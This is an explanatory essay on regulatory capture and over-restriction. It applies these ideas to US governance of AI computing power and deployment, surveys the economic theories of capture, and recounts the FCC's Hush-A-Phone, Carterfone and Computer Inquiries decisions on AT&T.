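# Regulatory capture and over-restriction in the governance of AI computing power and deployment

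## Who controls access to AI computing power and deployment

A body with power over a technology can fail the public through regulatory capture or over-restriction. Capture occurs when rules, or their enforcement, are steered away from the public interest and towards a regulated industry or some firms in it. For example, an export agency might approve a chip sale because the seller has friends in its leadership, even though its own analysts think the sale would do more harm than good. Over-restriction occurs when rules or decisions block or delay activity whose expected benefit to society exceeds its expected harm. The same agency might delay a university's chip order for a year over a risk it could have ruled out in a week. Both failures have a long history in telephone service, banking and medicine. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer setting for them because modern AI models need large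 amounts of computing power, and a fairly small number of public and private bodies decide who gets it.

### Why governments regulate through compute

In AI, "compute" means computing power, chiefly from specialised chips that work together by the thousand in data centres. Developers need it both to train a model (to fit it to a large body of data) and to run the trained model for users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for governing AI through compute. Five of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, one of the developers that such rules would bind, which is relevant to concerns about regulatory capture.

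The argument is mostly that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other inputs to AI. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical, so whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and inspectors can count them and read their speed off a specification sheet. A large cluster is also hard to hide, because 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and sit in a building that can cost billions of dollars and needs permits.

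Few firms make them, either. One company, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the market for making advanced chips to other firms' designs in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. (These shares are from 2020 to 2023 and may have moved.)

A satellite image can reveal a data centre but cannot show which programs are running inside, and most data centres do other work besides AI. A regulator that wants to know about a particular training run therefore still depends on the owner to report it.

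Because compute can be measured, lawmakers can set thresholds above which a rule applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, when renting that much compute cost at least $100 million. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. High thresholds are meant to leave small users alone. This is feasible because data-centre AI chips are a tiny share of all chips, fewer than one in 400,000 of those made in 2022 by Sastry and colleagues' estimate.

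### From the chip to the user

A gatekeeper here is a public or private body whose permission someone needs to obtain compute or to put a model into use (deploy it). Different gatekeepers control different steps between the chip factory and the user, and some of the powers people attribute to them exist only in bills that have not become law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls chip exports from the United States and can refuse export licences. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the licence requirement to five more countries, including Brazil and Singapore, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A general duty to check where exported chips end up is still a proposal, the Chip Security Act, which Congress is negotiating as part of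 the annual defence bill (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

Most AI developers rent chips over the internet from a cloud company instead of buying them. Sastry and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held most of the data centres outside China that could train a large model. Each of these companies can refuse a customer or cut one off, but it also earns money from every customer it accepts. For that reason, Sastry and colleagues would use public rules to decide what to do about risky customers and have the companies only cut off access.

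Government authority over cloud rental has been less clear. Export law covers goods and technology that change hands. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, describes the resulting gap, in which the controls restrict selling advanced chips to China but do not clearly apply when a Chinese firm rents the same chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers whom the chip controls shut out.

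The November 2026 rule restricts compute rental indirectly, by attaching a condition to chip sales. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute (roughly 760 H100s or more) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting it. Anyone who wanted to influence the rule would therefore have had to look beyond BIS.

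The Remote Access Security Act would add direct authority over renting computing power. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. IAPS thinks the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. A milder bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

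State and local governments mostly decide whether a data centre can be built in the United States, and they disagree over who should have the final say. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes states intervening both for and against construction. West Virginia has forbidden its counties and municipalities to limit data centres "in any way", while New York's governor has ordered a temporary statewide halt to new construction. Both measures are in force.

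A data centre cannot run without electricity, and the local utility, a regulated monopoly, usually controls access to it. If the utility finds that a new customer would strain the grid at peak demand, the customer has to wait for new lines or power plants. These typically take several years longer to build than a data centre, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). Developers can try to bypass the utility by generating power on site. They intend to do this for about a quarter of planned data-centre capacity, but by mid-2026 only 2.2% of the on-site power they had announced was running.

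Regional grid operators sit above the utilities in much of the country, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sits above most of those operators. How much FERC may decide about data centres is unsettled. In October 2026 it rejected most of a plan by PJM, the largest grid operator, to cut power to big customers that had not brought matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on the states' powers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM and other operators filed new proposals on 16 November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Utilities can already make a customer wait, but the new regional rules on how long and on what terms are still drafts.

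Governments have the least control over the last step, the release of a model. The developer usually decides whether to publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), sell access to it, or keep it in house. The Biden administration put some model weights under export control in January 2025, but the next administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the entry covering them, as Morrison Foerster notes. The government can still intervene in individual cases. In June 2026, for example, a US order took two of the developer Anthropic's models offline.

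In 2024, Sastry and colleagues also suggested that a cloud company could require audit results before hosting a large deployment. But this would cover only models that stay on large clouds. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, so once the weights are published or stolen, no obvious gatekeeper remains.

### How well the lever works in late 2026

Sastry and colleagues expected compute to become a weaker point of control over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a model needs 10²⁶ operations today, an equally able model in two years would need about 10²⁵ under the low estimate and less than 3 × 10²² under the high one, a difference of 400 times. With that much uncertainty, nobody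 can say how long a fixed threshold will continue to cover the models it was meant for.

The 2024 paper replies that efficiency also helps the richest developers. As long as more compute keeps making models more capable, the most capable ones will still come from the few developers who can afford the biggest clusters, and a regulator can still find those developers. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) disputes the premise. If each extra unit of compute improves models less than the last, developers with modest budgets end up close behind the leaders, and frontier abilities (those of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) may not stay scarce even if total compute is restricted. This conclusion comes from a theoretical model, and the paper cautions that the field is changing quickly. The disagreement is about how fast the returns to scale fall off.

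Another problem with thresholds is that they count only training operations, while developers now get a good deal of extra ability out of a model after training, by letting it reason at greater length or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement in the literature that training thresholds are still useful as a first screen but are not enough to support a regulatory regime alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies two more gaps. Developers can distil a large model into a smaller one that stays under the threshold, and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

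Most of this weakens the case for the training threshold, but less of it weakens the case for controlling chips and data centres. Running a model for millions of people also takes chips. By the 2024 paper's estimates, running models already used more compute than training them, and longer reasoning can only raise that share. Big data centres have also become more dependent on other people's consent. Lawson and colleagues cite a Department of Energy study in which data centres used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and would use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030. Loads that large are easy to see and hard to connect without a utility's agreement. With the new rule on remote access as well, compute looks like a poorer measure of how dangerous a model is than it did in 2024 but, if anything, a stronger means of controlling who can run AI at scale. US policy has not consistently tightened that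 control. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China gives Chinese developers high-end compute they would otherwise lack.

### The risks of controlling compute

Tight control over computing power has both benefits and risks, and Sastry and colleagues spend a good part of their paper on the risks. Some of these involve sensitive information. Reports on what customers do with rented chips could expose private lives and trade secrets, and a regulator that collects such reports becomes a target for thieves. Developers now closely guard how much compute went into a flagship model, since a rival could use that figure to work out what a copy would cost.

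The economic concern is that controls on computing power would add friction. People have mostly been free to compute without permission, and the paper accepts that this freedom accounts for much of the growth that digital technology has brought. A threshold that affects only the largest firms today will cover more and more ordinary firms as compute use rises, unless someone raises it. Over-restriction can therefore occur without any official deciding to be strict.

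Sastry and colleagues also warn about concentrated power. People who would misuse a mechanism for switching chips off remotely could gain control of it. Requiring several parties to approve a large training run stops any one of them from acting alone, but it also gives each a veto over technical progress. The more authority a government has over compute, the more reason corporations and other powerful actors have to try to use that authority for their own ends. Sastry and colleagues mention regulatory capture here but don't explain how it would happen. They propose safeguards such as yearly reviews of thresholds and a right to go to court.

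Compute is governable largely because there are few suppliers and few large data centres. This concentration also means that a developer whom one gatekeeper wrongly turns away may have nowhere else to go.

### What does and does not count as capture

Regulatory capture can make rules stricter as well as looser, so a rule's strictness is a poor guide to whose interests it serves. For example, a large cloud company might persuade a regulator to require identity checks that cost every provider the same tens of millions of dollars a year but catch hardly anyone whom cheaper checks would miss. The large company could easily afford the checks, but a new entrant might not survive the expense.

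A charge of capture needs evidence of what the public lost as well as of who lobbied. Rehman compares two versions of the Chip Security Act, finds longer deadlines in the later one, and assumes (as a self-described non-expert) that pressure from the chip industry explains the change. If that is right, the longer deadlines would be a case of capture if they benefited the chip makers and harmed the public, but not if a reliable location check takes that long to build. The chip makers are the people most likely to know how long it takes, and regulators need to hear from the firms they regulate. Ordinary procedure lets those firms comment. BIS is taking public comments on its November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on where the compute threshold is set.

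Over-restriction also needs to be judged carefully, because it depends on the benefit and harm expected at the time of the decision. A refusal was not excessive merely because the feared harm never came. Whether New York's moratorium is over-restrictive depends on how much the halted data centres would have benefited and harmed the state, and people disagree about both. Export controls on items that anyone can already get on the open market, which Sastry and colleagues mention, are easier to judge, because the seller loses a sale while the buyer can still get the item elsewhere.

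## How a regulator comes to serve an industry or to refuse too much

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how firms gain influence over their regulators, mostly in the oil, trucking and airline industries. Over-restriction has a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on lobbying.

### Industries that want to be regulated

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and benefits from it more than anyone else does. He thought the usual account, that a legislature imposes regulation on an industry to protect the public, was mostly backwards. Economists came to call his view capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

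Stigler starts from the fact that the state can force people to do things and firms can't. An industry can profit from that power in four ways. It can ask for cash, for limits on new competitors, for prices that nobody may undercut, or for measures that affect neighbouring products. (Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine, and airlines like it to subsidise airports.)

Stigler thought that most industries with political power would rather control entry than receive cash from the government. His example is the quota system that limited oil imports into the United States, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. By his figures, the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But cash would have attracted new refiners seeking a share, whereas the quotas kept the gains with existing refiners. In other industries, the state shut newcomers out directly.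 The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since Congress created the board in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though the freight they hauled grew immensely and thousands of would-be truckers applied for licences.

Voters have little reason to fight this, because $5 billion spread over the US population of the time comes to about $25 a head. That is too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile, and a voter who did study it couldn't vote on it separately, because elections are rare and each one covers hundreds of issues. Each large refiner, however, had millions at stake. According to the economics site ProMarket (2021), Stigler took this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a compact group of producers can organise more easily than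 a scattered mass of consumers. The producers can then offer a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. A legislator who turns down ten big industries can expect ten well-funded efforts to replace him, and support from the people he has saved a few dollars each won't make up for that.

Stigler's own evidence is uneven. He looked at the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, so that trucks competed less with trains. These three factors explain about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. The finding about roads fits a public-interest account just as well, since heavy trucks damage bad roads, so the case for railway influence rests mainly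 on the length of haul. It also rests on blatant rules in Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the train. A second test, on when states began to license barbers, lawyers and nine other occupations, was weaker. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler called the results "not robust".

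Stigler also knew of regulations that plainly hurt the industry concerned, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and treated them as exceptions. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, accounted for them in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In Peltzman's model, an official sets a price to win as much political support as possible. A higher price wins support from producers and loses it among consumers, and the official keeps raising the price until the next increase would lose as much support as it gains. The official stops below the price a monopolist would choose, because profits peak at that price and a small cut from it costs producers almost nothing, while consumers save on every unit they buy. The size of the gap depends on how well each side can reward and punish the official. If consumers organise, as they did in the 1970s, they can win substantial concessions. Because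 Peltzman's regulator responds to both sides, the model fits the mixed record of real agencies better than Stigler's simpler rule. It is also harder to refute, because almost any price could be the right compromise for some balance of political strength.

### Rules that hurt rivals more

The industries Stigler described wanted the state to keep competitors out openly, through licences and quotas. A safety rule can have the same effect without mentioning competitors. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises Peltzman's later view that even rules that do good on balance can harm competition, because big established firms cope with high compliance costs far better than small ones.

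Suppose a new rule costs every firm the same $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for an incumbent with $5 billion in revenue, but 25% for an entrant with $20 million, and few firms can survive that. If entrants leave and the incumbent can then raise prices by 0.5% without losing sales, it takes in an extra $25 million, or $20 million after compliance costs. A 0.1% rise would be enough to break even. The rule harms entrants because its cost is fixed. If it instead cost each firm 0.1% of revenue, the entrant would pay $20,000 and stay in business.

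This gives the incumbent a motive to support the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. Customers pay the extra $25 million, but if the rule prevents $100 million of harm, the public may well be better off. The incumbent would have supported the rule whether or not it prevented that harm, so its support is poor evidence about the rule's merits.

Regulation can also favor small firms. Stigler observed that they have more influence in politics than in the market, because they have votes and sympathetic legislators. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. Thresholds that exempt small AI developers favor small firms in a similar way.

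Bruce Yandle, an economist who became executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained why rules of this sort are so hard to get rid of. From 1976 he reviewed proposed regulations for the government. He expected to have to teach the regulators economics, but many of them already knew plenty, and some industry representatives seemed worried that he would succeed in removing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) bases its explanation on laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, gain customers when the legal sellers have to close. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, the bootleggers stand to profit from it, and the two groups don't need to meet.

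*Bootleggers & Baptists (2018)*, by an economist who served in several US administrations, finds alliances under each of them between groups that support a regulation on moral grounds and businesses that profit from it. The moral arguments that win differ a lot between administrations.

A licensing bill could draw support both from Baptists, who sincerely fear a dangerous AI model, and from a bootlegger, a developer who hopes to shut out competitors. The Baptists may be right about the danger, and exposing the developer's motive would not reduce it. Examining the bill's details is more useful. The bootlegger's influence would be easiest to spot in clauses that help the developer but do little for safety, such as an exemption for models already on the market or a requirement for an expensive form of audit where a cheap one works as well.

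### Firms that know more than their regulator

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a legislature that doesn't know enough to tell whether its own agency is serving it. The model includes a monopoly firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which decides what the firm gets paid. The firm knows whether its technology is efficient or inefficient, the agency sometimes finds out, and Congress has to rely on what the agency reports.

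An efficient firm benefits from passing for an inefficient one, because Congress would then allow for high costs and the firm could keep the difference between those and its actual costs. Economists call this gain an informational rent. In the model, the agency can prove what it has found but can't fake evidence, so it can help the firm only by claiming to have found nothing.

Suppose a firm gains $10 million if the agency regulating it does not report that the firm is efficient. Cash bribes are illegal and a future job is a clumsy way to pay someone, so giving officials a benefit they value at $1 costs the firm $1.25. The firm can therefore offer them at most the equivalent of $8 million. Congress can prevent the deal by rewarding the agency with at least $8 million whenever it reports that the firm is efficient. In general, (1 + λ) times the reward must be at least as large as the firm's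 gain from the agency's silence, called its rent, where λ is the extra cost of giving officials a dollar of benefit, here 0.25.

Congress can also make silence less valuable by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs, so that an efficient firm gains little by posing as an inefficient one. If the rent falls to $4 million, the reward can fall to $3.2 million. But a firm that gets its costs back has little reason to cut them. Even if nobody takes a bribe, the threat of capture therefore costs the public money, both in rewards and in waste.

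The model's most surprising result concerns which groups have influence. The agency's power lies in hiding information, so it can help only those who gain when Congress is ignorant. Laffont and Tirole's 1988 working paper gives the example of a polluting factory. When Congress doesn't know the factory's true costs, it settles for lower output, which pleases the environmentalists who live nearby as well as the firm. The two groups are "objective accomplices", and better-organised environmentalists can actually raise the firm's profit. Customers who want more output get nothing from the agency, since the truth already suits them. Opposing lobbies, in other words, do not reliably cancel out. (The result depends on the factory being indispensable. If Congress can close it, pressure from environmentalists may hurt the firm after all.)

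Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress itself serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. Their account of who knows what still fits AI well. The developer of an unreleased model usually knows more about it than any official does, and an official who has seen a worrying test result can do the developer a large favour by not mentioning it.

The sheer quantity of information can also skew a regulator's decisions, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes her argument that because US agencies have to consider every submission, an interest group can bury them in complicated material and get a favourable rule. An agency with six engineers and 10,000 pages of technical comments would have to spend its time on whatever the best-staffed companies chose to send, and consumer groups without the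 money to review the file would drop out. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith and every page is true.

Kwak focuses on what he calls cultural capture, where officials adopt an industry's view of the world without anyone paying them. He thinks people are more willing to believe someone they see as one of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone they know socially. The evidence comes mostly from experiments. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, though the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, researchers labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game, although the labels were close to random. Kwak also describes a visit by a new consumer protection bureau to a large financial institution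 in 2010. Someone who worked for the bank's regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had mistaken them for one of the visitors.

None of these experiments involved a regulator making a decision, and behavior in a bargaining game is limited evidence of how regulators write banking rules. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that critics who ask for proof have a point, because every regulatory decision has several possible causes and nobody collects data on social ties, such as whether the children of regulators and industry executives attend the same schools.

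A shared outlook can also make an agency too strict. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people with strong views about protecting the environment.

### Why a regulator may refuse too much

Let p be the chance that a product does harm, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit if all goes well. A regulator who cares equally about gains and losses should allow the product if

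(1 − p)B > pH.

A product might have a 95% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 5% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. The expected benefit is 95 and the expected harm is 50, so society gains 45 on average by approving it. But if the regulator gets three times as much blame for a unit of harm as for a unit of lost benefit, it counts the expected harm as 150 and refuses approval.

With the same B and H, society gains from approval as long as the chance of harm is below about 9.1%. The regulator who fears blame approves products only below about 3.2%, and so wrongly refuses those between the two figures. Under the same rule, a captured official who counts harm at only a third of its true size, perhaps with a job in the industry in mind, would approve products with a chance of harm of up to 23%, including those above 9.1% that should be refused.

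Regulators are blamed more for wrongful approvals than for wrongful refusals because the victims of an approval are easier to identify. They used a particular product, and a journalist or a court can trace the decision to the official who signed it. The victims of a wrongful refusal seldom know they were harmed, and nobody can say which patient an unapproved drug would have cured or which firm would have built something useful with the chips it couldn't buy. Yandle lists the cost of making a mistake among the costs that regulators try to keep down for themselves, and a wrongful refusal is the mistake they are least likely to be blamed for.

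People harmed by slow approvals occasionally organise. In 1988, according to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, AIDS activists took over the US Food and Drug Administration to protest against delays. These patients could organise because they knew that they were ill and that drugs were awaiting approval.

A regulator can weigh harm heavily without being biased. If a disaster would destroy trust in a whole technology, or could never be undone, that belongs in H. Strictness may also raise B, because buyers who trust the regulator may be more willing to try something new. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) examines how approval affects what buyers believe about products.

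Most regulators can also wait and test a product before deciding. Suppose the product above would yield its benefit evenly over ten years and then be obsolete. Each year of delay would lose 9.5 in expected benefit. A test that caught every harmful product would prevent 50 in expected harm, so it would justify a wait of up to about five years. A test that caught half of them would justify only about two and a half years. If the chance of harm were 0.5% instead of 5%, even a perfect test would prevent just 5 in expected harm, and waiting a year for it would lose more in benefit than it prevented in harm.

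Delay wastes far more of a product's benefit when the product will soon be outdated. If competitors will overtake it within a year, a six-month test uses up 47.5 of the expected benefit to save at most 50. Delay also hurts new companies most, because they have to pay staff and investors without the existing sales that support an incumbent. Stigler cites an estimate that federal price reviews, including the delays they caused, made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state. However, an approval, unlike a delay, often can't be reversed. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator can't recall them, whatever later tests show.

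### How to test a charge of capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that larger firms may get what looks like protection from an agency that approves products, even if producers haven't captured it. He disagrees with Stigler, who encouraged people to read rules and decisions that favour big firms as capture. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models such an agency, with drugs as the main example. In each period, the agency can approve a product or wait to learn more from new evidence, while political pressure on it rises and falls.

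A regulator may approve established companies' products faster than newcomers' without favouring them. An agency that has checked forty of a company's products knows roughly how far to trust the company's tests, so it needs less new evidence for the forty-first. Patients may also press much harder for the first treatment for a disease than for the fifth, which benefits companies that arrived early. Someone who knew only that incumbents waited six months and entrants twelve could not tell these causes from favouritism. Comparing firms with equally good evidence and similar track records would help. If the gap disappears, the agency's experience with incumbents is the likelier explanation, whereas a remaining gap makes capture more plausible, though other causes are possible.

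*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard for claiming that a regulator has been captured. It defines capture as regulation being steered towards the industry "consistently or repeatedly" through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour more than once, and connect those moves to something the industry did on purpose.

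Much well-known evidence falls short of this. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it is only a prediction by someone with a stake in the matter. They are equally critical of an argument about limits on cotton dust in factories. The economist Kip Viscusi noted that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply, presumably because the cost now kept newcomers out. That could be true, but the limits might also have lasted because Congress finds it difficult to change anything, or because the public liked them.

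The hardest part of the test is determining the public interest. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, then looking for policy that serves the industry instead of the statute's purpose. This gives investigators a definite standard and works well when an agency ignores its own law. It works badly in the cases that interested Stigler most, where the industry got the statute it wanted, because an agency that faithfully carried out the oil quotas, for example, would not be judged captured.

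Capture also comes in degrees. Kwak, following the same book, distinguishes strong capture, which leaves the public worse off for having the regulation, from weak capture, which takes away only part of the benefit. A weakly captured safety agency still prevents some harm, so abolishing it would give up that protection. Carpenter and Moss complain that, too often, people who allege capture want to scrap the agency without asking whether they could repair it.

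In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) thought the economists' version of capture theory was the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. Forty years later, Carpenter and Moss still found many claims that nobody had demonstrated or disproved. There is better evidence that political pressure affects agencies. In one study Yandle cites, the Federal Trade Commission was less likely to act against firms based in the districts of congressmen who sat on its oversight committees, which looks like favouritism. In another, the commission's behaviour followed the balance of liberals and conservatives on those committees, which might only show an agency answering to elected politicians.

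A strict standard of proof can miss real capture, since firms that influence regulators can hide what they do, and a true charge may fail for lack of documents. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the Carpenter and Moss book in The New Rambler, predicts that the book will have the most influence on people who never open it and who use its authority in political fights. An industry could easily use the standard in that way, by treating every unproved charge of capture as refuted.

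## Telephone and radio regulation in the United States

American telephone regulation provides better evidence about capture than regulation of most other industries, because the parties argued in public hearings and courts reviewed the results. Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934 to oversee interstate telephone service and decide who could use the radio spectrum, the frequencies that broadcasters and other radio users share. The largest company it regulated was AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's local telephone service and made its own equipment.

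AT&T wrote its own terms of service, called tariffs, and filed them with the FCC. One tariff barred customers from attaching anything to a telephone unless the telephone company had supplied the attachment. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1982) later observed that the local company had held a monopoly on the equipment in people's homes as well as on the lines.

### Hush-A-Phone

In 1921 the Hush-A-Phone Corporation began selling a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear the caller. AT&T told sellers and users that the cup violated its tariff, and some distributors stopped selling it. *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956), a D.C. Circuit ruling, settled whether customers could use the cup. More than 125,000 had gone into use by then.

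The company complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC held hearings in 1950, issued a preliminary decision against the company in 1951, heard oral argument that November, and dismissed the complaint four years later, in December 1955. It found that the cup did no physical harm to the network, and it rejected as "largely conjectural" AT&T's claim that the clumsy device would leave more phones off the hook. But a caller who pressed the cup to their face for privacy sounded up to 13 decibels quieter and somewhat distorted at the other end. The FCC called this a "public detriment" that outweighed the caller's privacy.

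The court reversed the decision in November 1956. The muffled sound affected only the two people on the call, and AT&T admitted that a customer was allowed to get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which could distort the voice even more. The judges held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

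In a footnote to the ruling, the judges explained how the procedure itself favoured AT&T. AT&T could sell a device until the FCC ordered it to stop, while Hush-A-Phone couldn't sell a competing one until the FCC gave permission. The FCC's four years of silence therefore did AT&T no harm. The FCC had also refused to count the cup's other benefit, a quieter line, because customers could get a switch from AT&T that did the same job. The judges thought this was a poor reason, and it seems to have served only to protect AT&T's product.

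Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires a repeated pattern, and the FCC's decisions on AT&T formed one. After losing in court, the FCC told AT&T to stop banning harmless devices. AT&T filed a new tariff in 1957 that still banned any device connecting its network to another system. The FCC let the tariff take effect and for years quoted the ban to people who asked what they could attach. The economic historian Peter Temin writes that the FCC "eagerly" accepted AT&T's thin arguments about harm in the 1940s and 1950s. The reason isn't clear from the record. Officials may have shared AT&T's belief that one company had to run the whole system, which would be closer to Kwak's cultural capture than to a bargain.

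### Carterfone and the registration of equipment

The next challenge came from Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor. His Carterfone had a cradle for a telephone handset and passed the sound between the telephone and a two-way radio, so someone on an oil rig could talk to someone at home. Carter had sold 3,500 by the end of 1966, mostly through dealers. AT&T sold no such product but threatened to suspend service on lines that used Carterfones, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*.

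Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court sent the question of the tariff to the FCC. AT&T argued that it couldn't take responsibility for the quality of a network it only partly controlled, and that makers of outside equipment would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both arguments. The FCC found that AT&T hadn't shown that harmless devices interfered with its responsibilities, and said that if AT&T improved the network, the owners of outdated equipment would have to adapt or disconnect. Because the tariff banned harmless and harmful devices alike, the FCC struck down all of it and declared that it had been unlawful from the start. AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards and block devices that did damage.

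The FCC's hearing examiner had wanted to limit the ruling to the Carterfone. Temin attributes the change largely to Bernard Strassburg, the official in charge of telephone regulation, who was then studying how computers would use telephone lines. Strassburg insisted that AT&T explain exactly how a device would damage the network. Inconvenience to the device's own users, which had been enough in the 1955 decision, no longer counted.

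AT&T's next tariffs let customers attach their own equipment but made it expensive. The telephone company still had to supply the dialling equipment, as the FCC noted in 1969, and customers had to connect outside devices through a protective coupler rented from AT&T. John Higdon (1992), in *Exactly What Was Carterfone?*, remembered paying $100 to install the coupler for an answering machine and another $5.50 a month. This is one annoyed customer's memory, but it suggests that a company can lose a ruling and still keep much of its advantage by writing the technical conditions.

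In June 1972, according to History of Computer Communications, Strassburg set up a joint proceeding with the state regulators to set the terms on which customers could connect equipment without a coupler. The FCC adopted registration rules in 1975, and they survived a court challenge in 1977, almost three decades after Hush-A-Phone's complaint. Under the rules, once a manufacturer showed that a device met published limits, such as those on voltage and signal strength, anyone could buy it and plug it in. Independent firms sold telephones, answering machines, fax machines and modems this way. Modems, which turn computer data into sounds that a telephone line can carry, later brought millions of households online.

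### The Computer Inquiries

In 1966 the FCC opened an inquiry into whether it should regulate companies that processed customers' data over telephone lines. Fifty-five corporations sent in thousands of pages, many of them complaining about the attachment ban and about telephone rates designed for voice calls. According to History of Computer Communications, the FCC's staff had neither the time nor the expertise to make sense of the responses, so in 1968 they hired the Stanford Research Institute to analyse them. Hiring outside analysts was a sensible defence against what Wagner calls information capture, in which industry floods a regulator with material.

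The FCC decided in 1971 to leave data processing largely unregulated. After a second inquiry, which ended in 1980, it regulated "basic" services, which carried a customer's signal unchanged, but not "enhanced" services, which stored or processed it. A firm could lease lines and start an online service without asking for a licence. Cybertelecom (2016), drawing on a paper by Jason Oxman that the FCC published, links both Carterfone and the Computer Inquiries to the growth of the internet.

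The policy also helped delay voice mail. To stop AT&T from using its telephone monopoly to subsidise computer services, the FCC required it to keep the two separate. In 1981 AT&T asked to offer voice mail from its ordinary telephone exchanges, and the FCC refused. The court decree that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from offering voice mail until 1988, and they launched it in 1990, five to seven years late. The FCC had expected other firms to provide the service, but none offered it to households and small businesses. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimates that voice mail was worth $1.27 billion a year to its users by 1994, with a plausible range of $480 million to $2.1 billion. He criticises regulators for never comparing this loss with the harm they feared.

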